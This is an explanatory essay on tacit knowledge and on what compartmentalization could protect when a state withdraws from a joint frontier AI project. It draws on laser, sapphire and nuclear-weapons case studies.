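# Tacit knowledge and what compartmentalization can protect in a joint frontier AI project

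## Joint AI projects, departing members and five kinds of know-how

In a joint frontier AI project, several states would pool money, computing power and staff to build AI models that match the most capable ones in existence. If a member withdrew, its researchers would go home after months or years of work on the shared models, and the remaining members would want to know what those researchers could rebuild on their own. Much of the answer depends on tacit knowledge, which is know-how that people have not put into words or symbols, and perhaps cannot, so they pass it on mainly by working together. Explicit knowledge is expressed in words, numbers, diagrams or files, and anyone with access can copy it without the author's help. A project can also use compartmentalization, dividing its information so that each person sees only the part their work requires.

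### Proposals, and a laboratory that has yet to open

Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) set out a detailed plan in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* for "AI bridge powers", mid-sized economies that have substantial AI resources but cannot keep up with the United States or China alone. They argue that states would save money by sharing a training run instead of each paying for their own, because training a model costs the same for a small country as for a large one, while the cost of using it grows with the number of users. They project that the leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from $0.5 billion in 2025, and that the computing cluster behind it will cost over $20 billion. They cite CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and Airbus as precedents.

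The plan also depends on recruiting researchers. Abecassis and colleagues count 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers as coming from or working in countries other than the United States and China, and they want bridge powers to "call home" as many as possible. The count overstates how many might come, since it includes people who don't intend to move, such as a Canadian-born researcher settled in California. But if national ties are strong enough to draw researchers into a joint project, a member state that withdraws can appeal to the same ties to get its researchers to leave.

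*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) instead favours a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies. It argues that the allies would rather pay to join an American-led project than stay outside, and that if Washington shut them out, they could pool their resources in their own project. Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, goes further, suggesting that frontier efforts merge into a single, highly secure project called "CERN for AI". Other people use that name for a publicly funded rival to the commercial laboratories, an institute that only tests models, or a European computing programme, so a state that supports a "CERN for AI" has not necessarily agreed to build frontier models with anyone.

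As of early December 2026, no group of states appears to be training a frontier model together. The closest effort is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched with the European Commission on 2 December. According to the Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026), it will combine public computing capacity with private investment in one research laboratory. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports an expected start in the second quarter of 2027 and a focus on frontier AI models, while the Polish newspaper article *Powstanie europejskie laboratorium AI* describes work on technologies beyond today's large language models, such as models of the physical world and new learning methods.

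The resources are modest compared with the projections above. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* reports over €1 billion for the first phase, of which private partners have pledged €800 million over five years, partly as computing time and engineering help. The seven states are considering a further 100 million hours a year on graphics processors, the chips used for most AI training. That would equal about 11,400 processors running continuously, fewer than half the 24,000 in Jupiter, Germany's public supercomputer.

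A consortium of the member states will own the EFAI laboratory, which will hire its own researchers. A government that pulled out could stop lending its computers, but it would have to persuade the scientists to come home, because it would not employ them. The founders have not settled the licences for results, models and model parameters. If the laboratory publishes nearly everything, a departing member will lose little and the others will have little left to protect.

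The AI Alliance, a group of companies and research bodies rather than states, is also planning a shared frontier model. Its Project Tapestry held a first workshop in Paris in May 2026, with about 30 participants. No state has yet left a joint frontier project, so evidence about what departing members take with them has to come from older technologies and from AI companies.

### How a frontier model is made

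The work starts with data preparation, in which engineers collect text, computer code, images and other material, remove duplicates and rubbish, and decide how much of each source to use and when. Most of the raw material is public, as Abecassis and colleagues note, and the expensive part is the labelling and annotation that companies buy from experts. A laboratory's secrets at this stage are therefore largely its *data recipe*, the choices of sources, filters, mixture, order and practice tasks that turn raw material into training data.

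Next comes pretraining, which uses most of the data. A program feeds the model a stretch of text and has it assign a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. If the model gave the true next token a probability p, the penalty is −ln p. A probability of 0.5 costs 0.69 and a probability of 0.01 costs 4.6. The program averages the penalties over a batch of text, works out which way to nudge each number inside the model to reduce the average, and makes a small change:

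w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here w is one of the numbers, L is the average penalty (the "loss") and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. The program repeats this step over trillions of tokens.

That one line involves several kinds of know-how. *Model weights* are the numbers w that the model learns in training, and anyone who has them and suitable hardware can run the model. *Code* is the software that prepares the data, runs the update across thousands of chips and later serves the model to users. The learning rate is a hyperparameter, a setting that people choose before or during training. If it is too high, the loss can shoot up and ruin the run, and if it is too low, the run wastes computing time. Repeating a full-sized run to find the best value is too expensive, so teams experiment on small models and extrapolate, sometimes wrongly. *Hyperparameter lore* is experience of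 which settings work at which scale, which fail, and how to rescue a failing run.

The published cost of a model may not reflect how much of this experience went into it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the American research organisation RAND, cites the Chinese company DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for the computing cost of the final training run of its V3 model. That figure left out all the earlier research and the trial runs on architectures, algorithms and data. A team that had worked on those trials could skip many of them the next time.

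A freshly pretrained model continues whatever text it receives, so developers use post-training to make it a better assistant. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and further training adjusts the first model's weights so that its answers score better. Laboratories also train models on practice tasks with checkable answers, such as programming problems with tests, and these tasks are also part of the data recipe.

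Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe post-training techniques as typically cheap for the gain they bring, and warn that small teams could apply them to public base models. A departing team might therefore benefit from post-training know-how without matching the project's pretraining. Not all post-training is cheap, since leading laboratories now also spend heavily on very large reinforcement-learning runs.

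Evaluation runs alongside the other stages, though it is formally the last. Researchers test partly trained models on standard problem sets, look for dangerous or unreliable behaviour, and compare versions that differ in a single choice. The results shape the next round of experiments. *Research taste* is skill at choosing which of many possible experiments deserve the computing time and at interpreting their results, such as judging whether a two-point gain on a test is an improvement or noise. Researchers use it at every stage, and of the five kinds of know-how it is the hardest to find in written records.

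The RAND researchers classify this know-how differently. Their term "algorithmic insight" covers techniques and design know-how that materially improve AI systems, including methods of curating data and tricks that make a finished model cheaper to run, but not raw datasets or model weights. Data recipes and much hyperparameter lore fit this definition. Research taste fits less well because it is the ability to find the next technique, not a technique itself.

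### Copied files, repeated instructions and skill

Knowledge can leave a project as a copied file, when someone takes the weights, the code or a design document on a drive or through a network. The copy works as well as the original. Weights leave in practically no other way, because a model with a trillion of them, stored at two bytes each, fills two terabytes, which nobody can memorise.

People can also remember an instruction and repeat it. An invented example of about the right length is "Filter the web text with a small model trained on textbooks." Brass-Gershovich and colleagues stress that an insight's value has little to do with its size. Participants in their 2025 workshop thought that the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design underlying modern language models, was compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call. By contrast, someone who remembered the outline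 of an end-to-end training pipeline with tens of thousands of lines of code would still have to write the code again.

Skill moves only with the person who has it. An engineer who has overseen several large runs may sense from a loss curve that a run is about to fail, without being able to say which feature of the curve she is responding to. Her notes would not contain that ability, but she could teach it to colleagues back home over time by sitting next to them during runs.

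One piece of know-how often exists in several of these forms at once. The RAND researchers give the example of a training recipe that its developers hold as code, as internal documents and in their heads, so a thief could get it by breaking into a server, stealing a document or talking to a developer. A project can limit copying by restricting access, logging downloads and closing accounts on the day a member leaves. These measures do not remove remembered instructions or acquired skills, which are the main concern when a whole national team goes home.

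A returning team also needs resources at home to use what it knows. A stolen weight file gives its holder a working model straight away, while a training recipe is useful only to a recipient with enough chips, data and engineers to carry it out. Economists call the ability to use outside knowledge absorptive capacity. A withdrawing state would have more of it than most thieves because the returning team supplies the engineers, but the state would have to provide the data centre itself.

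### Two meanings of "protect"

A project can protect a piece of knowledge by making sure the departing team never has it. This is the aim of compartmentalization, which the RAND researchers make the central principle of their security levels for AI developers, since fewer people can pass on the complete picture if fewer hold it. Members of a joint project have reason to resist compartmentalization because each pays partly to learn. The research itself also makes it difficult. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues observe that research teams often need broad access to pretraining insights to apply and improve them.

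The word also has a weaker meaning, in which the team lacks some of the knowledge and needs longer to rebuild it. Even then, its members know that the method works, which keeps them from giving up too early, and they may know roughly where to look.

Delay can still be valuable. The RAND report cites an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of language-model performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a team whose methods were 16 months out of date would need four times as much computing power as its former partners to get the same result. A real team would probably need less than that, because it would keep reading published work and making its own discoveries. The estimate is also an average, and individual insights stay useful for anywhere from weeks to years, so a one-year delay might outlast the value of one secret but barely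 reduce the value of another.

Claims that a project has "protected" its know-how are easy to misread unless the meaning of "protected" is clear. Even if neither state took any files, a state that never saw the data recipe is in a very different position from one that can reconstruct it in nine months.

### A hypothetical withdrawal

Suppose that a joint project employs 400 researchers and that 40 of them come from a state that withdraws. The 40 have held ordinary research posts in data preparation, pretraining, post-training or evaluation. The project closes their accounts on the day of withdrawal, and they take no files. Their government has some computing capacity and wants them to keep building models.

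How much the 40 people who leave take with them depends on what they could read and what they worked on, as well as on their number. If the project let everybody read everything, each of them leaves with whatever one person can absorb of the whole. If it kept them all in evaluation, they may know exactly how good the models are and very little about how to make one. They also lose 360 colleagues, without whom they can't do some of the things they did in the project. An engineer who used to rescue training runs with five others may leave without any of the five.

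## What tacit knowledge is and how it differs from a secret

An engineer who can sense a failing run from its loss curve knows something she can't put into words. The physical chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi named this kind of knowledge tacit. In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) wrote that "there are things that we know but cannot tell," and gave swimming and riding a bicycle as examples. He could say that he knew how to ride, but not how he kept his balance. In a later book he added the example of faces, which people recognise among thousands without being able to explain how.

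Polanyi's explanation is that people using a skill rely on many details while attending to something else, as a typist relies on the positions of the keys while she thinks about the words. If she turns her whole attention to one detail, he argued, it loses its meaning for the task. A typist who starts watching the keys slows down, and she would struggle to describe movements that she makes only while thinking of something else.

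Thornton (2013) points out in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* that "cannot tell" is ambiguous. It could mean that nobody can ever put the knowledge into words, or only that nobody can put all of it into words at once. The difference matters when a state withdraws from a joint project. If its returning researchers can describe what they know a piece at a time, they can write a manual for their colleagues at home; otherwise, those colleagues will have to learn by working beside them.

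### A laser that nobody built from the literature

In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins studied how such knowledge moves between laboratories, using the transversely excited atmospheric pressure (TEA) laser as his test case. The laser produces its beam in carbon dioxide at ordinary air pressure, and the hard part was sending an even electrical discharge through the gas instead of a spark. A Canadian defence laboratory had a working model in early 1968, kept it classified for two years and announced it in 1970. The equipment cost only £500 to £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

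In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to. He interviewed staff at all of them, and later at the North American laboratories that had helped them. Nobody he interviewed had built a working laser from written sources alone, even with unpublished drafts and internal reports, although several had tried. Every laboratory that succeeded had been in contact with one that already had a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or staff exchanges. In four of the twelve transfers of know-how Collins mapped, somebody had moved to another laboratory for a long period.

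Some of the gaps in the written accounts were deliberate. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article always contains enough to prove that you have done something but never enough to let anyone else do it. Scientists who received visitors often answered their questions without volunteering more, and one described his practice as "nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth".

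Other gaps arose because the scientists describing the laser did not know which details mattered. Collins gave an example in Physics Today's *Q&A*. The wire between a large capacitor and the laser's top electrode had to be short, because a long wire had too much inductance, meaning it resisted rapid changes in the current. People who had visited a working laboratory copied the metal framework that held the capacitor up close to the electrode. People who had only a circuit diagram, which shows what connects to what but not how far apart the parts are, naturally stood the heavy capacitor on the bench. This made the wire too long, so their lasers looked right but did not work.

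Written instructions could also make the job seem harder than it was. One laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that builders had to follow them very precisely. A British group found the machining impossible. Another British group filed its electrodes roughly to shape using templates, an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimated that a conversation between the British laboratories might have saved about six months and £2,000.

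He also heard of two failed attempts to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built the laser. If the same holds for AI, a withdrawing state would gain less from an official who had read every technical report than from an engineer who had kept one training run going.

Collins acknowledged that his case suited his argument unusually well, because the field was new and much of the know-how was in visible equipment. He also did not claim that contact was indispensable. A British government laboratory and a French one were no more than six months behind the Canadians in building the more advanced version, so a capable group could invent it independently.

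### Sapphire, silk and grease

His later study, Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, concerns a measurement that Western laboratories failed to reproduce for about 20 years. Physicists use a "quality factor", or Q, to describe how slowly an object stops ringing after something strikes it. If the object vibrates f times a second, the time it takes to fade to about 37% of its starting vibration is

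t = Q / (πf)

Builders of gravitational-wave detectors wanted mirrors with a very high Q because they add less noise to the signal. Vladimir Braginsky's team at Moscow State University reported values for sapphire of up to 400 million. Groups at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow could not get above about 50 million. The small crystals in these experiments vibrated about 40,000 times a second, so the Russian figure corresponds to a fading time of about 53 minutes and the Western one to less than seven.

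The experimenters hang a sapphire cylinder in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber, set it ringing with an electric field and use a laser to watch the vibration fade. Energy can also escape into the thread, the clamp or the remaining air, so clumsy measurements nearly always underestimate the crystal's quality.

In 1998 members of the Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow, and a Russian physicist whom Collins calls Checkhov then worked in Glasgow for a week, but neither visit produced a high reading. The Glasgow group spent three more weeks on a crystal Checkhov had left with them, trying 20 different ways of hanging it, and measured a Q no higher than about 20 million. When they wrote to him, he checked his notebooks and found that the crystal was not as good as he had told them. They carried on because they had come to trust him while working with him. In June 1999 he returned with another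 crystal, and after 90 hours in the laboratory over a week, they measured a Q of over 100 million.

The Glasgow physicists thought that patience was the main thing Checkhov had taught them. They used to accept a value if several runs in one morning gave the same answer, whereas he would go on making tiny adjustments for days. He also did his exploratory runs in a poorer vacuum, which halved the two and a half hours they had been spending pumping out the air. He hung the crystal on short silk threads, where they had used longer steel piano wire. The thread needed grease, and nobody could put the right amount into words. Too little made the thread stick and slip, and too much made the crystal wobble. Checkhov sometimes greased the thread by running it across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. The Glasgow group found that only some people's skin was suitable, and they began to distinguish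 "Fred-grease" from "George-grease" in the laboratory notebook.

Some of this was already in print. The Moscow group's book, published in English in 1985, recommends a fatty film, such as pork fat, where the thread touches the crystal, and includes a drawing of a very short thread. Readers could easily have taken the drawing as a rough sketch rather than a guide to the thread's length.

Collins blames missing tacit knowledge for at least some of the delay, but there may have been other causes. Western physicists could not rule out that the Russians had special crystals, and the Moscow group left them in doubt. An Australian group also reported briefly in July 1999 that it had reproduced the result independently. But once the Glasgow group learned the method, one of its members repeated the measurement at Stanford on an American crystal, with no Russian present.

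That last step resembles what a departing team would do. Most of the people in both studies were outsiders who had articles and a few short visits, while researchers leaving a joint project would have worked inside the source laboratory for years. Tacit knowledge therefore hinders a state that steals documents much more than one that brings its people home. The returning researchers would also know that the method works. One physicist told Collins that the helium–neon laser takes so much patience to start that nobody would believe in it without having seen it work, but "once you know it will go you can do it."

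### Relational, somatic and collective knowledge

Collins later concluded that he had been using the term "tacit knowledge" for several different things. His *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010) divides tacit knowledge by what prevents it from being made explicit.

Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could describe if somebody made the effort. Collins writes in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to reviewers of the book, that it is tacit "for no deep reason". It may go unsaid because someone is keeping it secret or does not realise what the other person needs to hear. Collins now counts much of what the laser builders lacked as relational tacit knowledge.

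Somatic tacit knowledge depends on the human body and brain, as balancing on a bicycle does. Polanyi gave a formula for this, in which a rider tipping over at an angle α while moving at speed v should steer into a curve whose radius is proportional to v²/α. No human can ride by working this out, but a robot with fast enough reactions might. Collins therefore counts somatic knowledge as explicable in principle, even though the explanation won't teach anyone to ride. The engineer's feel for a loss curve may also be somatic. If so, a monitoring program that learned to predict failing runs would be like the robot, able to do the task without teaching her colleagues how she does it.

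Collective tacit knowledge belongs to the practices of a community. *Troubling the Tacit* (Amidon, 2022) reports Collins's example of driving, in which changing gear is much the same in every country but dealing with other drivers depends on unwritten local conventions. In another of Collins's examples, machines can do much of a master baker's work but can't judge how much variation in the bread is acceptable. An AI laboratory might have similar shared standards about how much evidence justifies an expensive training run. Collins sees no way, given current knowledge, to make collective tacit knowledge explicit.

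Other scholars dispute Collins's account of collective tacit knowledge. Turner (2013), in *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge*, argues that Collins's evidence shows only that people interact, not that a group holds knowledge of its own. Pinch (2013) questions some of Collins's examples and conclusions. The disagreement could matter to a team that has left. Forty colleagues who go on working together might keep most of their shared standards if Turner is right, but may gradually lose them once cut off from the other 360 if Collins is right.

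The kinds of tacit knowledge usually occur together, and a learner can't easily tell them apart because learning any of them normally requires contact with somebody who already has the knowledge. The distinction is still useful to a joint project because relational knowledge is the part that its staff, or a departing team, could write down.

### Why people leave things unsaid

Collins gives several causes of relational tacit knowledge, and each has a likely counterpart in AI development. The AI cases that follow are invented.

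A laboratory might publish its model's design and test scores but leave out the rule it used to filter web pages, although the rule would fit in one sentence. Collins calls this concealed knowledge, and it is the only cause of tacit knowledge that amounts to keeping a secret. *At the margins of tacit knowledge* (Lynch, 2013) stresses that secrets count as tacit only in relation to particular people and circumstances. Outsiders have to guess the filtering rule, but the staff who apply it every day know it explicitly and could repeat it on the day they left.

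Ostensive knowledge is easier to show than to say, such as how much grease to use. Suppose a project pays people to rate a model's answers and wants them to reward caution without rewarding evasion. A written guideline covers the easy cases. For the rest, a new rater goes through a few hundred answers with an experienced rater, who points out which are too timid and which are reckless.

Sometimes the expert and the learner pay attention to different things, which Collins calls mismatched salience. A visitor might ask detailed questions about the learning rate and get honest answers, but never hear that the team checks every batch of data for duplicates overnight. The hosts don't mention it because they assume everyone does it.

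People can also pass on something useful without noticing it. Suppose a team copies an old script that happens to mix the training documents unusually well, but nobody has ever compared it with another script. A second team writes its own from a published description and gets a worse model. Collins would call this unrecognised knowledge, as with the builders who copied a short wire without knowing why it had to be short. Thornton objects that those builders knew nothing about the wire and succeeded because they copied it. This matters in practice because the project can keep a useful script after its researchers leave, but would lose a useful habit they had picked up from each other.

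Finally, knowledge may stay tacit because there is too much to tell. Collins noted in the sapphire paper that journals have no room for every detail, and he later named "logistics" among the reasons for this (quoted in Amidon). An AI project might make 10,000 small changes to its data pipeline over two years, each easy to explain, but explaining them all would take too long. An engineer who left would remember some of her own changes and very few of anyone else's.

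### Did it pay to write it down?

In *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness*, the economists Cowan, David and Foray (2000) criticise how their profession uses the word "tacit". They argue that much of the knowledge people call tacit is merely unwritten, because writing it down would have cost more than it was worth.

Suppose a guide takes 200 hours to write and saves each newcomer 20 hours. It saves time overall only if more than ten newcomers use it. A stable team of six would not write the guide, and an observer might conclude that the team's skill was impossible to put into words. A joint project of 400 people, with staff arriving from several countries, probably would write it. Software that transcribes and summarises meetings further reduces the work of writing things down. How much know-how is written down therefore depends partly on the project's own decisions.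 A government that withdraws can also get more of it written down afterwards, for instance by paying its returning researchers to spend their first months recording everything they remember.

Collins concedes much of this with his category of relational knowledge. His case studies also suggest where the economists' argument fails. Nobody could have paid the early laser builders to write down that a short wire was important, because they did not know it. Better documentation did not end the need for contact either. By the time of the 1974 study, one article on the laser included scale drawings, manufacturers' part numbers and instructions for making a special tool. An American laboratory that set out to follow it first telephoned the authors to check the measurements, and after the call decided to make the electrodes from graphite instead of aluminium.

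A reader also needs skills that the manual does not teach. Collins illustrates this with algebra. A teacher can explain in one week how to move a term to the other side of an equation and change its sign, but the pupil must already know how to use symbols, which people learn gradually. A training guide written for experienced engineers would be much less useful to people who had never run a large job.

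The economists' view is stronger over long periods. Collins himself describes how difficult procedures become routine as scientists discover which details matter, teach each other and eventually build equipment that does the hard part automatically. The sociologists' view is stronger in the first years of a new technique, and techniques for training frontier models are often that new. *Collins's Taxonomy of Tacit Knowledge* (Soler and Zwart, 2015) recommends that anyone who describes knowledge as tacit or explicit should add for whom and when. With that addition the two views are fairly compatible, since the same method can be tacit for a new recruit this year and written in a manual three years later.

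### Written down, secret and easy to carry

Tacit knowledge may or may not be secret. The Canadian laser was secret until 1970, but even after it was announced, other people could not build it from the articles. How easily someone can carry knowledge out of a project is a separate question, and in practice the three properties do not always go together.

The invented filtering rule is secret, but an employee can remember it without trying. A departing team can take it with them whether or not the project wrote it down, so the project can keep it from them only by never telling them.

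The inventors of the sapphire measurement had described it in a book that anyone could buy, yet Western groups took until 1999 to master it. Keeping thousands of chips working together through a long training run is probably similar, because textbooks and free software explain much of it but few people have done it at the largest scale. A project cannot protect such a skill by classifying documents. It could only limit who gets to practice, which would leave it with fewer people able to do the work.

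The weights of a large model are the opposite case, because nothing about them is tacit and the project may guard them closely. They are easy to carry out as a copy but too large to carry out in memory.

### What the recipient can do with it

The value of the knowledge a team takes away also depends on the recipient's absorptive capacity. In the laser study, the number of visits a laboratory needed depended partly on the expertise it already had. One scientist at the Canadian laboratory looked at another group's laser and saw that its success depended on the inductance of the transformer, which builders then thought unimportant. He credited his previous experience, and a less experienced visitor could have missed it.

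As an AI example, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues imagine that an adversary had obtained reinforcement learning from human feedback before its inventors published it. The adversary would have gained a way to improve any language model it could train, then and in every later generation, though not a working model. That might be worth more than a single stolen model.

They add that a recipient who can't make full use of an insight may sell it, pass it to someone better equipped, or use it to close one particular gap. A joint project could therefore be wrong to assume that a departing member is harmless because it has few chips. The member might have a wealthy ally, or it might buy the chips later, although by then the rest of the field may have caught up with what its researchers knew.

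### Six properties of an insight

The six properties that the RAND researchers use to describe algorithmic insights also help to compare weights, code, data recipes, hyperparameter lore and research taste. Size, access, medium and observability affect how hard an insight is to protect, while transferability and shelf life affect how much an adversary would want it. The last column applies each property to a departing team.

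| Property | What it describes | What it means when a team leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Size | How much information the insight contains and how intricate it is | People can remember a short trick, but they have to rebuild a large system |
| Access | How many people need it for their work | If many people use it, some of them probably come from the departing state |
| Medium | Where it exists: documents, code, weights, hardware or people's minds | Closing accounts cuts off the files and leaves the memories |
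| Observability | Whether outsiders can infer it from the system's behaviour | Former staff know what to look for in the project's later models |
| Transferability | How easily it works on other models, hardware or tasks | A method tied to the project's own chips may be of little use at home |
| Shelf life | How long it stays valuable before something better replaces it or others discover it | A delay helps the project only while the insight still gives an advantage |

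Some techniques are easier to observe from outside than others. Outsiders can partly infer a model's design from its test results and the speed of its answers, and they could easily see that companies had begun to sell models that reason at length before answering. A subtle training trick may leave no visible trace, but members of the departing team already know which tricks the project was using when they left.

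The properties need one adjustment, because they don't fully capture how hard an insight is to pass from one person to another. The RAND researchers use "transferability" to mean how well an insight carries over from one model or machine to another. A method might work on every model and still take a year to teach. Their "medium" property covers part of this, since it includes tacit knowledge in experts' minds, but it does not record how long a colleague must work beside an expert to acquire that knowledge, or how many experts must leave together for the method to work at home.

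## The argument that nuclear weapons could be uninvented

If some know-how exists only in people and their practice, a society could lose it by stopping the practice. The sociologists of technology Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi applied this idea to the atomic bomb in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). Several prominent American defence scholars had compared the bomb to fire, a discovery that nobody could undo. MacKenzie and Spinardi replied that this is true only of the knowledge that people have written down. MacKenzie's book *Knowing Machines* includes the argument as a chapter, *Tacit Knowledge and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*.

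The argument starts from the claim that designing and making nuclear weapons takes tacit knowledge as well as physics that anyone can look up. If design and production stop for long enough, the experienced people retire and die without passing it on. Anyone who later wanted such weapons might have diagrams, reports and even old warheads, but would have to work out much of the craft again.

MacKenzie and Spinardi suggest two generations as a long enough gap. They mention flint chipping, a skill that died out in industrial societies. Some archaeologists believe they have recovered it, but they had no complete instructions to follow and can't be certain that they chip flint as Stone Age people did. "Uninvented" therefore means only that rebuilding the weapons might be as hard as building them was originally, so a determined state might still be able to do it.

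### A laboratory planned for 43 people

The argument's earliest evidence comes from the American wartime project. In May 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, who would direct the Los Alamos laboratory where the first atomic bombs were developed, thought that "three experienced men" and about as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. That autumn the physicist John Manley planned a laboratory for 18 physicists, 20 assistants and five secretaries, and Oppenheimer enlarged the plan only slightly. Less than three years later the technical staff was about 3,000.

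The physicists had enough theory, but they all underestimated the practical work. When the first recruits arrived in April 1943, Robert Serber gave them five lectures that set out the idea of the bomb in some quantitative detail. Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, had advised a friend not to join because he thought putting a bomb together would be easy once the nuclear material was available. The physicists expected to buy some of the hardware from the military but had to design it themselves. In 1944 they found that plutonium from the production reactors behaved differently from the tiny samples they had studied, and they abandoned one of the bombs they had planned. They hired an entomologist and other biologists for their skill at handling very small samples. Manley had imagined the laboratory as something like a university physics department, but it became an organisation in which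 most recruits had one narrow task.

The growth from 43 people to 3,000 is good evidence that the known physics was not enough, but it is weaker evidence about tacit knowledge. Some of the new staff were there because the project decided to purify plutonium on site. Once someone had measured how reactor plutonium behaved, they could write it in a report. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that the physicists might have lacked only explicit knowledge from metallurgy and engineering. They think the history suggests the physicists lacked more than that, but add that historians had not studied it with this question in mind.

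### Computer codes and designers' judgement

By the 1980s weapons design had become fairly routine, and designers had some of the fastest computers in the world. Their programs for simulating an explosion, called codes, ran to between 100,000 and a million lines each. If explicit knowledge could ever replace tacit knowledge, it should have done so here. MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and retired laboratory staff about unclassified aspects of how they worked.

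The designers did not think the codes were sufficient. One said the codes explained 95% of the physical phenomena at best and sometimes only 50%. Designers thought a prediction was pretty good if the energy released came within 25% of it, and they would not use a new code until it reproduced the results of earlier tests. Between 10% and 30% of American nuclear tests were done to check the models rather than a particular weapon. Even a correct prediction could be puzzling, since several models might fit the same result and only one might hold up in other conditions.

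Designers used what they called judgement where the codes fell short. This was a feel for which parts of a code to trust and which small changes to a weapon mattered. One designer tried to write this down in a classified textbook but could not, because the subject was "too dynamic". A newcomer with a suitable physics background needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully competent. One interviewee estimated that the United States had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s, down from a peak of eighty around 1976. Designers also reviewed one another's proposals severely, so a design that reached a test reflected the judgement of senior colleagues as well as its author's.

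Manufacturing the weapons also took judgement. Parts sometimes had a nick or a scratch, and discarding or fully testing every damaged part would have cost too much. Designers at Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, therefore decided whether such parts could be used, in 150 to 200 cases a month for each type of weapon. Laboratory staff said the documentation had never been exact enough to guarantee that a factory could reproduce a weapon, and that production workers learned to fill the gaps.

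Many of these witnesses opposed a ban on nuclear testing, so they had an interest in claiming that only experienced people with access to tests could be trusted. MacKenzie and Spinardi point out that staff who favoured a ban also relied on judgement, and that the laboratories' computing specialists, who had most reason to defend the codes, did not claim that codes were enough. A more serious limitation is that almost all the interviewees had worked on very sophisticated weapons. MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that judgement may matter much less for simpler ones.

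### States that had to redo the work

The approximate dates that MacKenzie and Spinardi give suggest that a state with a detailed description of another state's bomb still could not build one quickly, as it should have been able to if documents were enough. The intervals in the table are the differences between these dates.

| State | Programme began | First atomic test | Years to first test | First hydrogen bomb test | Years from atomic to hydrogen |
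|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | 1952 | 7 |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | 1953 | 4 |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | 1957 | 5 |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | 1968 | 8 |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | about 9 | 1967 | 3 |

The Soviet Union had a stolen description of the American bomb and Britain had scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, but each took longer to build its intended copy than the Americans had taken to build the original. China had nobody with experience of a successful design. Two Soviet weapons designers went there, but their hosts remembered them as "mute monks who would read but not speak", and they left in 1960. US officials have said that China later gave Pakistan the detailed design of a bomb that China had already tested, and that Pakistani engineers still took several years to master one part of it.

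Iraq is the best case for asking whether a state can make up for missing tacit knowledge by buying equipment, because international inspectors examined its programme in great detail after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraqi scientists had searched the open literature thoroughly, obtained relevant computer programs and bought much of the specialised equipment from Western companies. They still had no weapon after about 15 years. An Israeli air raid had made their reactor useless in 1981, but the programme was also short of skilled people.

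Even a laboratory in the same country could struggle to design weapons. When Livermore opened in 1952, its cleared staff could read what Los Alamos had written, but relations between the two laboratories were poor and few of the newcomers had designed a weapon. Livermore's first two tests, in 1953, failed, and the first left the tower that held the device standing. The laboratory did not have a successful test until 1955. But Livermore had chosen to try a new approach rather than copy Los Alamos, so the failures also reflect its ambition.

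The first tests by states outside the United States all seem to have worked, which counts against the view that the skill could hardly spread without the people who had it. The intervals in the table are also a poor measure of difficulty, because every state had to produce its own nuclear material as well as design a weapon, and some worked with more money and urgency than others. MacKenzie and Spinardi say that one can't derive a standard time for designing a weapon from such figures. They also note that most of the states in the table moved from the atomic to the hydrogen bomb faster than the United States had, and infer that tacit knowledge may matter more for a first weapon than for later ones.

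"Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons" gives several reasons not to exaggerate its conclusion that nuclear weapons could be uninvented. Later builders know that a bomb can be built. The British test of 1952 weakened the belief in France that only a superpower could build one, and the French government committed itself to a bomb in 1954. Later builders also know which approaches worked, so they need not pursue several at once, and they can draw on skills from civilian nuclear power and conventional military engineering. Finally, nobody knows how much skill it would take to build a weapon much cruder than any that a state has tried to build.

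*Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (Dennis, 2013), an article in the CIA's journal, argues that a lack of tacit knowledge will rarely stop a programme but will probably make it fail more often at the start, cost more and take longer. That delay gives other governments time to notice and respond. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* puts more weight on documents, describing the spread of explicit knowledge as extraordinarily helpful to several national programmes. Stolen papers let Soviet scientists pursue fewer approaches but spared them little of the experimental work, which fits both accounts.

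### Who holds the knowledge

Benjamin Sims, a sociologist, argued in 2007 that MacKenzie and Spinardi give the designers too much credit. Knowledge of nuclear weapons is spread over many specialties, each with its own tacit skills, and it changes form over time. Sims uses the term "transactional knowledge" for knowing how these specialist groups work together. A physicist with transactional knowledge knows what the machinists can do, what to ask them for and when their objections should change the plan, even if she can't machine a part herself.

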